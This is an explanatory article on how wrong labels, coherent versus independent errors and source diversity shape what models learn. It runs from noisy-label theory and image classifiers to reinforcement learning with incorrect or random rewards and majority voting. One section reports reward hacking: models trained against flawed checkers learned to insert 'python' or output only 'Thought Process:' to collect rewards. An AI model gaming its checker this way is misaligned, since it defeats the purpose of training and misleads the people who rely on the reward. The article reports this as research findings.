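# How diverse training data and incorrect sources affect what a machine learning model learns

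## Errors, sources and what it means to learn the right answer

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. A source is any person, site, annotator or simulated expert that produces some of those examples, such as someone who labels photographs, the author of a web page, or a chess player whose games end up in a database. Sources make mistakes and contradict one another. A model trained on all of them at once could learn the correct answer, the most common answer, a mixture of answers, or who holds which view.

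Researchers use the term label noise for training examples with wrong answers, and they call the share of such examples the noise rate, usually written η (eta). The term comes from classification, the task of sorting inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes. Ordinary text has no separate labels, but a sentence that names the wrong capital of Australia is equivalent to a mislabeled example. Because of how training works, whether the wrong examples agree with each other often matters more than the noise rate.

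### Training and frequency matching

Given an input, a model assigns a probability to each possible answer. A loss function turns the probability of the recorded answer into a penalty, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the average penalty. The algorithm's only information about which answers are correct comes from the records, so if an annotator labelled a picture of a cat "dog", the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make "dog" more probable.

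Language models learn the same way from text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a large text corpus. Suppose the corpus completes the same sentence about Australia's capital with "Canberra" 70 times in 100 and with "Sydney" 30 times. A model that gives Canberra the probability q has an average loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is about 0.61. A model that gave the true answer 99% would have a loss of about 1.39, more than twice as high, because each occurrence of Sydney would add a large loss. With enough data, the objective therefore favours frequency matching, in which the model gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, whether or not the answer is correct.

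Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general argument for a weaker property. Consider all the strings to which a model assigns more than some threshold probability. If their total probability differs from their total share in the corpus, the loss can be lowered by multiplying their probabilities by some common factor and rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, so training has not reached a minimum. A well-trained model's totals should therefore roughly match the corpus. The argument holds whether or not the strings are true, and Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" among the reasons pretrained models repeat falsehoods.

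A model doesn't always have enough data on a fact. Many facts appear in a corpus once or never, so the model has no frequencies to match and must generalize from other text. The same work derives a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when every document is accurate. For facts that do follow a pattern, generalization can lead the model to the correct answer, because a rule that explains the correct examples also predicts answers to questions where the records conflict.

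Frequency matching also describes models fresh from pretraining better than finished products. After pretraining, developers use fine-tuning (more training on a smaller dataset) and reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good answers). OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its actual success rates before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. *The One-Word Census* (2026) pooled the answers of 105 language models in 96 categories such as deserts and minerals. The most common answer in a category made up 63% of the answers on average, compared with the 12% expected from sampling by general word frequency. This comparison is crude, because how often "Sahara" occurs in text differs from how often it answers a request to name a desert. Still, a finished chatbot's answers may not reflect the proportions in its training data.

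### Probabilities, answers and activations

The 70/30 model names the wrong capital of Australia 30% of the time if it samples from its probabilities, but it is always right if it gives its most probable answer. Always choosing the most probable answer is called greedy decoding, and it is the limit of low-temperature sampling, which sharpens the probabilities before drawing from them. The parameters are the same in both cases, so whether the model "learned the right answer" depends on whether we mean its most probable answer, which is correct, or its probabilities, which give the correct answer only 70%. Choosing the most probable move can also let a generative model of chess games outplay the people it imitates, because that choice works like a majority vote over their moves.

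Learning the right answer can also mean a third thing, that researchers can detect the answer in the model's activations, the numbers each layer of a neural network computes from its input. To do this, they train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations to predict, for example, whether a statement is true.

The three readings can give very different results. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small language model of 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. Half were valid, and half had been made invalid by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES every time, so its top answers gave no sign that it had learned to tell them apart. But its score for YES tended to exceed its score for NO by more when the conclusion was valid. When one valid and one invalid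 conclusion were picked at random, the valid one had the larger gap about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe on the model's activations reached 96% on types of argument left out of the probe's training. Most of the model's errors came from a misplaced threshold for answering YES, since a single correction to it, fitted on other arguments, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

For factual questions, the gap can be wider. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs correct answers to a question with plausible wrong ones, and defines a model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which a given score ranks the correct answer higher. On about 1,700 questions and three open models, knowledge measured with a probe's scores was on average 40% higher than with the best score based on output probabilities, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma.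 For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

Probe results also need caution. Villuri and colleagues found that ten features of the visible text can predict whether a model's free-form answers are correct as accurately as a probe does, so a good probe score need not reveal anything hidden. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026) trained probes on plain statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. The probes got the negated statements almost perfectly backwards in the early layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but worked in the middle layers. A claim about what a model knows "internally" therefore depends on the layer probed and the statements used to train the probe.

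### Errors that scatter and errors that agree

Independent errors differ from source to source, so no single wrong answer becomes common. Ten pupils who each slip somewhere in a long multiplication will probably write ten different wrong products. Coherent errors follow one consistent false rule or story, so the wrong examples support each other. Ten pupils who believe that you add fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms will all write 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3, and will agree on every other sum of fractions too.

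The number of different errors in the training data also affects how learning should be measured. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, considers a question that is answered correctly in half of the training examples, while the other half splits evenly over N different errors. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/N. With ten possible errors, each gets 0.05, so the correct answer beats any single error even though the model has no preference for truth. With one coherent error, the correct answer and the error each get 0.5. A fair test of whether a model favours the truth has to compare the correct answer with the total probability of all the errors, but many experiments compare it with only one.

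Data diversity, or variety in the training data, is an equally slippery term, because people use it for at least three things:

- Variety of sources: a thousand annotators label the photographs instead of one.
- Variety of topics or tasks: the corpus covers law and cookery as well as chemistry.
- Variety of wording: the same fact appears in twenty different sentences.

If one author restates a false claim in twenty ways, the wording becomes more varied but the number of sources stays the same. Having many sources does not guarantee independent errors either, because a hundred websites that copy from one encyclopedia will also copy its mistakes.

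### Learning from random errors

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives the classical result on wrong labels. It uses the example of a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers by searching every traveller for a while. Occasionally the search misses contraband, or finds someone else's contraband on an innocent traveller. In the formal version, each example is drawn with its correct label, which is one of two classes, and the label is then flipped with probability η, independently each time. The learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

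Suppose that a candidate rule is truly wrong on a share e of all inputs. It disagrees with a recorded label in two situations: the rule is wrong and the label is right, with probability e(1 − η), or the rule is right and the label is wrong, with probability (1 − e)η. The two add up to

disagreement = η + e(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has e = 0 and disagrees with the labels at the rate η. Every other rule disagrees more, as long as η is below 1/2. Random flips don't change the ranking of the rules, but they multiply the differences between their disagreement rates by 1 − 2η. At η = 1/2 the labels carry no information, and above 1/2 the rule that fits them best is the opposite of the correct one.

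Noise shrinks the gap between two rates, so telling them apart takes more examples. Each rate must be estimated to within about half the gap, and the number of examples this takes grows with the inverse square of the gap. Noise that multiplies the gap by 1 − 2η therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/(1 − 2η)². The table shows the effect for a rule that is wrong on 10% of inputs. Its last column gives the effective sample size, the number of clean examples that would be as informative as the noisy set.

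| Noise rate η | Correct rule disagrees | Rule with 10% true error disagrees | Data needed, relative to clean labels | Effective size of 10,000 noisy examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 26% | 2.8 | 3,600 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 42% | 25 | 400 |
| 0.45 | 45% | 46% | 100 | 100 |

The full bound appears, with a modern proof, in a survey chapter by Diochnos (2026), *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. To find a rule with true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, from a list of H candidates, it is enough to have

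m = 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples. For a thousand candidates, a true error below 10% and 95% confidence, that comes to about 5,900 examples at η = 0.2 and about 212,000 at η = 0.45. These are sufficient numbers, and generous ones: Laird later replaced ε² by ε. The noise factor itself will not go away. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) contains a matching lower bound, with the same 1/(1 − 2η)², that binds even learners with quantum computers. For infinite families of rules, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a sample size that grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the distance of η from 1/2. That is the same factor up to a constant.

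The learner does not need to know the noise rate η in advance, because the rate at which the best rule disagrees with the data is an estimate of it. However, Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be intractable even for very simple families of rules. The theorem therefore guarantees that the data contain enough information to identify the answer, but not that a practical algorithm will find it. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) apply the idea of effective sample size to language models, as one reason for adding a data-quality term to the formula that predicts a model's loss.

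### More than two classes

With two classes there is only one way to be wrong, so all wrong labels for a given input agree. With K classes the errors can spread out. If they spread evenly, the correct label appears with probability 1 − η and each of the K − 1 wrong labels with probability η/(K − 1). The correct label is the most common one as long as 1 − η is the larger of the two, which works out as

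η < (K − 1)/K.

For two classes the limit is the familiar 1/2. For ten it is 90%, and for a hundred it is 99%.

Suppose someone takes a clean dataset with ten classes and redraws 80% of the labels at random from those classes. Each redrawn label has a one in ten chance of being correct, so the noise rate is below 80%. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the noise rate as η = (K − 1)p/K, where K is the number of classes and p is the share of labels redrawn. In this example it is 72%. The correct label appears 28% of the time and each wrong label 8%, so the correct label is still more than three times as common as any single wrong one.

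Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, given unlimited data and no special treatment of the noise, a suitable neural network reaches the best possible accuracy at any noise rate below (K − 1)/K for K classes. The guarantee covers only the network's top answer. The network's probabilities will match the noisy labels, so in the example it would give the correct class a probability of only 28%. Someone who knew the noise rate could correct the probabilities by subtracting the 8% that errors add to every class and rescaling the remainder. With finite data, a large network may also memorize individual wrong labels without learning a rule that carries over to new inputs.

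### Where the guarantee stops

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), another survey, describes random flips as relatively benign among the standard kinds of noise, and a small change to the set-up shows why. If the ten classes and the 72% noise rate stay the same, but all the errors for each class fall on one neighbouring class, wrong labels for a cat always read "dog". Then 72% of the labels on cat pictures are "dog" and 28% are "cat". The limit on the noise rate drops from 90% to 50%, as Priebe and colleagues point out.

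An average noise rate below one half can also mislead. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs that both belong to the positive class. The first makes up 10% of the data and is mislabeled 60% of the time; the second makes up 90% and is mislabeled 48% of the time. The average noise rate is 49.2%. The correct rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but a false rule that calls the first input negative disagrees with only 47.2%. More data would only make the learner more likely to choose the false rule.

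Diochnos shows, following a theorem of Kearns and Li, that if an adversary can replace whole examples, including their inputs, no learner can get its error below ε once the corrupted share reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 5%, that share is under 5%. The attack does its damage by concentrating the errors, putting every forged example on one rare input until that input's two labels are equally common. An adversary who can only flip labels, and only on examples that chance selects at a fixed rate below 1/2, makes learning no harder than random noise does.

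The favourable results therefore require the correct answer to be more common than each wrong answer on essentially every question. Independent errors meet this condition even at very high noise rates, because they are spread across different wrong answers, but a low average noise rate does not guarantee it. When errors agree on one wrong answer and correct answers are in the minority, the model learns the wrong answer however much data there is. The theory relies most heavily on the assumption that errors do not agree with each other, and experiments on image classifiers, contradictory mathematics and planted web documents test that assumption.

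## Image classifiers and reasoning models trained on wrong labels

Even when noisy labels contain enough information to identify the correct rule, a large neural network can memorize its training examples instead. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave random labels to all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained standard image networks on these labels, leaving the other settings unchanged. One network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random labels but only 9.8% on new photographs, where guessing gives 10%. With true labels, the same network scored about 86% on new photographs. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95% of the random labels.

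Zhang and colleagues showed that networks that generalize well on true labels also have enough capacity to memorize random ones, so the standard measures of capacity cannot explain why these networks generalize. When the researchers randomized only some of the labels, the networks again fitted every label, right or wrong, and their accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. A single network can therefore learn a general rule from the correct labels and memorize the wrong ones.

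### Patterns first, exceptions later

Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual examples. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits 100 times, each time from a different random starting point and for a single pass through the data. The network classified some digits correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time, as one would expect if it had found a pattern that some examples fit better than others. When they replaced the images with random static, all examples were about equally hard.

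The researchers then randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels and tracked accuracy on separate, correctly labelled images. This accuracy peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then declined as the network fitted the wrong labels. A likely reason is that thousands of images of cats all push the parameters towards the same pattern, whereas only one photograph pushes them towards fitting any given wrong label. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed the memorization of random labels with little harm to learning from real ones.

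A network learns common patterns before it memorizes exceptions, so researchers can use its loss partway through training to find wrong labels. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", the network at that stage predicts "cat", and the recorded label has a large loss. Sorting the examples from largest to smallest loss therefore puts many wrong labels near the top. One established family of methods for noisy data keeps the examples with a small loss and treats them as clean (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*).

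The method works only before the network memorizes the wrong labels. It can also mistake unusual photographs with correct labels for errors, because they have a high loss too. Finally, it requires errors that follow no consistent pattern. If annotators labelled every husky "wolf", the network would learn this like any other pattern, and the wrong labels would have a low loss.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a related method on ten widely used datasets. They compared each label with the predictions of a model that had not trained on that example. Human reviewers then checked the labels flagged as possible errors and confirmed that about half were wrong. From this the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. Newer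 datasets for language models also contain errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, which grades the individual steps of mathematical solutions.

### Diluting clean labels with random ones

A network that learns patterns first might learn them even when most labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested this by keeping a fixed set of correctly labelled images and adding increasing numbers of images with random labels. With ten classes and 100 random labels for every clean one, about 10 of the random labels are correct by chance, so on average 11 of every 101 labels are correct and each wrong class gets 10. The table gives their results at the highest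 noise levels, with label shares calculated the same way.

| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Share of the correct label | Share of each wrong label | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 classes) | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% (true class among the top five guesses) |

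The MNIST result is for a noise rate of 89%, just below the theoretical limit of 90% for ten classes. Larger networks were more accurate than smaller ones. A perceptron, which has only one layer, fell to 40% accuracy on the same data. Label shares alone do not predict accuracy. In the ImageNet row, the correct label is about 200 times as common as any wrong one, yet the network still makes many mistakes, presumably because telling 1,000 categories apart is much harder than telling ten apart.

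Real annotators do not err uniformly, so Rolnick and colleagues also tested structured noise on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels for every clean one. At first, the correct label made up about 14% of the labels and each wrong label about 9.5%. They then gradually concentrated the errors until the most common wrong label was as common as the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two were nearly tied. It made little difference whether the most common wrong digit was one that networks often confuse with the right one. The results agree with the theory up to the tie, but the experiment did not test what happens when a wrong label becomes the most common.

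Images that did not belong to any of the classes reduced accuracy less. When Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labeled photographs from a different dataset to CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only about half as much as with mislabeled photographs from CIFAR-10 itself. Adding randomly labeled images of static had no noticeable effect.

### How many clean labels are enough

Tolerating this much noise takes a lot of data. The network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST with 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 with 50. Accuracy dropped quickly below this critical number and improved little above it. Rolnick and colleagues found that the critical number rises slightly faster than the ratio of noisy to clean labels.

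With α random labels per clean one, the correct label's lead over each wrong label is 1/(1 + α), so under the inverse-square rule for random label flips, the total amount of data needed should grow as (1 + α)². Going from α = 10 to α = 50 should therefore take about 21 times as much data. In the experiment, the total rose from 22,000 to 510,000 examples, a factor of 23. The rule comes from a simpler setting with two classes, so the close match may be partly luck.

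Rolnick and colleagues attribute this tolerance to averaging during training. At each step, the algorithm computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters, for every example in a small batch and averages them. Random labels on pictures of the digit 3 are spread about evenly across all ten digits, so their gradients roughly cancel, while those from the slight excess of correct labels add up. With 100 random labels per clean one, only one or two labels in a batch of 128 are guaranteed to be correct, so the remaining signal is weak and the cancellation imperfect. Consistent with this explanation, larger batches made the networks more robust.

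The researchers also simulated an infinitely large batch by calculating the average effect of the noise exactly. Apart from a constant factor, the loss then becomes

loss = −ln p(correct class) − α × (average of ln p over all classes).

The second term is smallest when all classes are equally probable. Noise therefore makes the network less confident without favouring any wrong class. With this loss, accuracy did not fall as α increased.

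Diluting a dataset with randomly labelled examples is different from replacing its labels, although both can produce the same noise rate. Randomly redrawing 90% of the labels on 50,000 correctly labelled photographs leaves only 5,000 labels that are guaranteed to be correct. Adding 450,000 randomly labelled photographs to the original 50,000 gives the same proportions but keeps ten times as many clean labels. Zhang and colleagues replaced labels, which is one reason their networks look more fragile. Rolnick and colleagues concluded that losing correct examples does more harm than gaining wrong ones. Dilution still does some harm, and for a given number of examples, clean labels always gave better results than noisy ones.

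### What networks keep after memorizing

Later work showed that memorizing wrong labels can damage a network's answers much more than its inner layers. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained image networks on partly shuffled labels, usually until the networks fit nearly all the labels. They built a simple probe for each layer. For every class, the probe finds the main directions in which the layer's activations vary across the training images with that label. It assigns a new image to the class whose directions best match the image's activations.

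With one exception, the probe classified new images significantly better than the network when applied to at least one layer, even though it used the same corrupted labels. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the largest improvement was 119%, so the probe was more than twice as accurate as the network. These gains are relative to low network accuracy, because Ketha and Ramaswamy left out the usual techniques that limit memorization. A probe built with the true labels usually did even better.

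Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, went further and made every label random. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they used data augmentation, so the network saw each photograph in many versions, with random crops, flips and colour changes. Only the network's last layers fitted the random labels. After training, the researchers classified test images by comparing the network's inner features for them with those for training images whose true labels they knew. This classified 76% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 12% for a network trained without augmentation and 41% for an untrained network.

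Random labels contain no information about what a photograph shows, so the useful features must have come from the photographs. To give every version of a picture the same label, the network had to find what the versions have in common. These features did not identify which pictures were cats, so the researchers had to supply that information afterwards. In Ketha and Ramaswamy's experiment, by contrast, some of the labels were still correct, and even a probe built on the corrupted labels could use the correct ones.

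### Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

Developers now use a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train language models to reason, and it also depends on labels. The model writes several solutions to a problem, such as one in mathematics. A program compares each final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The usual algorithm, GRPO, scores each solution by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight match the key, those two solutions score about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. The algorithm then makes solutions with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable.

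A wrong label on a photograph always affects training, but a wrong answer key matters only if the model sometimes gives that wrong answer. Yang and colleagues call a wrong key inactive if the model never produces its answer. All the model's solutions then get the same reward, so their scores are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model sometimes produces the wrong answer, the key is active and training reinforces the mistake.

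For errors that strike at random, the theory of noisy labels carries over almost unchanged. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that the checker rewards a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a correct one. Correct answers then earn 1 − ρ⁻ on average and wrong ones ρ⁺. GRPO compares solutions with each other, so what counts is the difference,

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If both error rates equal η, then J is 1 − 2η, the factor by which random label flips shrink the gap between a correct and a false rule. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that the model improves more slowly when J is small but positive, learns nothing when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative. Experiments on programming tasks reproduced the boundary at J = 0.

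Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which one model fits this picture. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, when trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions. It reached 76% with correct rewards and learned nothing when half were flipped. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, where J is still 0.4, so the result depends on the model as well as the noise.

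### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

The difference between model families became clear in 2025. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct answer keys and with several kinds of bad reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training. To make the incorrect keys, they took the model's most common answer to each problem and kept only the problems where that answer was wrong.

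| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss, or by an answer key that is always wrong, produced most of the gain that correct keys produced. The simple theory predicts no gain from a coin toss, because J is zero. It predicts harm from an always-wrong key, which never rewards a correct answer and sometimes rewards a wrong one. On Llama and OLMo models, however, the same rewards mostly produced no improvement or a decline.

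Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the Qwen model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before any reinforcement learning, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code, and those solutions were right far more often than the ones without code. Training with spurious rewards raised the share to 90% or more. The researchers got much of the same benefit without training by forcing each solution to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the model's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

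Random rewards cannot favour solutions with code, so something else in the training must. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit on how much one update may change the probability of a token. The effects of random rewards would cancel out on average, but clipping cuts off some updates and not others, and the remaining updates tend to strengthen whatever the model already does often. When the researchers removed the limit, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

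Other researchers doubt that the gains reflect reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the contrast between Qwen and Llama but attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in the model's training data. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text for 55% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for only 4%. Shao and colleagues themselves found a clear advantage for correct keys on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data had been collected, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers through which such training switches a model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

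The starting scores may also be too low. Qwen's base model is very sensitive to the wording of its instructions, so part of the apparent gain may come from learning the expected format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

These explanations differ on what the model already had: a useful habit, memorized answers, or a skill hidden by poor formatting. None requires the model to have learned mathematics from the wrong rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies this idea, using training with random rewards to measure what a model can already do.

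### What wrong keys cost

Some people took the *Spurious Rewards* results to mean that correct answer keys hardly matter. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked a random sample of 20 supposedly incorrect keys and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognize that two forms of an answer were equivalent. Using GPT-5 models and manual checks, they removed 16% of the data and kept 12,769 problems whose keys were actually wrong.

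Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on these keys scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for the format of its answers. The drop grew steadily with the noise rate, from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. The paper calls this destructive, but such a small drop with every key wrong could also mean that most of the model's improvement didn't depend on the keys.

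Zhu and Kang also let the models try each problem several times. The model trained on wrong keys then scored up to 6 points lower than the untrained model, even though it scored higher on a single try. Training had made it more consistent in using what it knew, but it could no longer find some solutions it had found before. The wrong keys came from mistakes the model tended to make, so it matched them easily, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys.

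Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also replaced correct keys with a model's own most frequent mistakes, but found a milder effect. With up to 30% wrong keys, most of their models stayed close to the results of clean training. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70%. Llama models, and Qwen on less familiar puzzles about graphs, got worse at 50% and above. In mathematics, Llama's training reward was almost the same however many keys were wrong, which suggests that the model was memorizing them. The results at low noise are compatible with the loss of a point or two that Zhu and Kang measured, but the results at high noise are harder to reconcile. The two groups used different problems and mostly different model sizes.

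Rahman and colleagues tested whether earlier training explains the difference between the families. They trained a small Llama model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The model then improved under reinforcement learning even with 70% wrong keys, whereas the standard version had not. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning gave much smaller gains. Apparently, a model that already reasons well can use the correct keys to improve a general method that also works on problems with wrong keys.

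Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems with half the answer keys wrong and checked its answers against the true ones. Its accuracy at first rose equally on problems with correct and incorrect keys, and later fell behind on the mislabeled ones. Arpit and colleagues had seen the same pattern in image networks.

Wrong answer keys lowered accuracy even when they were inactive, meaning that the model never produced those answers itself. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% with 10% inactive wrong keys and 36.1% with 50%. The total stayed at 800 problems, so the higher noise rate also left only 400 correct keys. Yang and colleagues then replaced a key with the model's own most common answer whenever that answer was stable and becoming more frequent, which raised the average at 50% noise to 44.9%.

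Methods that correct for a known error rate work less generally. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) added random errors to the rewards, accepting 10% of wrong answers and rejecting 20% of correct ones. Its corrections brought models close to the results of clean training. Zhu and Kang tried one of these corrections on their incorrect answer keys, gave it the true noise rate, and saw no consistent benefit. The correction assumes that errors don't depend on the question, but a model's own mistakes do.

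Human errors can be just as harmful. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 62% of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected them. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

Much of this evidence comes from one model family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so noise may well harm other models more than the typical result suggests.

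### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

When a checking program makes the same error across thousands of problems, a low error rate offers little protection. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks, in which the checker wrongly accepted any solution containing the word "python". The model learned to write the word, and its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct checker. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

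The checker's initial error rate matters less here than whether the model ever happens to produce the trigger, because training then makes the trigger more common. The same thing happens with flaws that nobody planted. In another study in the survey, a language model acting as the checker tended to accept solutions that only began as if reasoning would follow. By the end of training, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

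## Chess players and simulated experts: models that outperform their sources

A network trained on labels that are 89% wrong can still recognize most handwritten digits, so it outperforms the process that labelled its data. Similarly, a model trained on the games of weak chess players can play better than any of them. The usual explanation is that the model's output works like a vote among its sources.

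### The arithmetic of voting

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, analysed groups that decide by majority between two options, one of which is correct. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out, his jury theorem assumes that all members are equally competent, are more likely to be right than wrong, and err independently. The majority is then right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is more likely to be wrong than right, larger groups do worse.

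If five independent sources are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (34.6%), exactly four (25.9%), and all five (7.8%). With 101 such sources, the majority is right 97.9% of the time, according to List and Goodin's *Epistemic Democracy* (2001).

List and Goodin extended the theorem to votes among many options, where the option with the most votes wins. The correct option only has to be more popular than each wrong one, which is also the condition for learning from noisy labels with many classes. In one of their examples with five options, each voter picks the correct one 30% of the time and each wrong one at most 20% of the time. A group of 101 voters chooses correctly 81% of the time, and a group of 301 does so 98%.

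Correlation between errors removes most of this gain. A correlation of 0 means that one source's mistake tells us nothing about the others, and a correlation of 1 means that all sources are right or wrong together. *Odds Law* (2026) derives how many independent sources would give equally stable vote shares:

effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ),

where n is the actual number and γ (gamma) is the correlation between any two. However large n becomes, the effective number stays below 1/γ. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation that turns the effective number into the accuracy of the majority. The table applies it to sources that are each right 60% of the time.

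| Number of sources | Independent errors | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 65% | 63% |
| 101 | 98% | 73% | 67% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 74% | 68% |

At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand sources are worth no more than five independent ones.

However, *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites work by Kaniovski showing that groups with the same competence and the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies. Suppose that sources are right 70% of the time on two thirds of questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Their individual accuracy is 60% and the correlation between them is 1/12. The majority of a very large group gets the first kind of question right and the second kind wrong, so its accuracy is 67%. Now suppose that all sources are right on one ninth of questions and each is right 55% of the time on the others.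 Individual accuracy and correlation are the same as before, but the majority of a very large group is almost always right. The share of questions on which most members are wrong limits a large group's accuracy.

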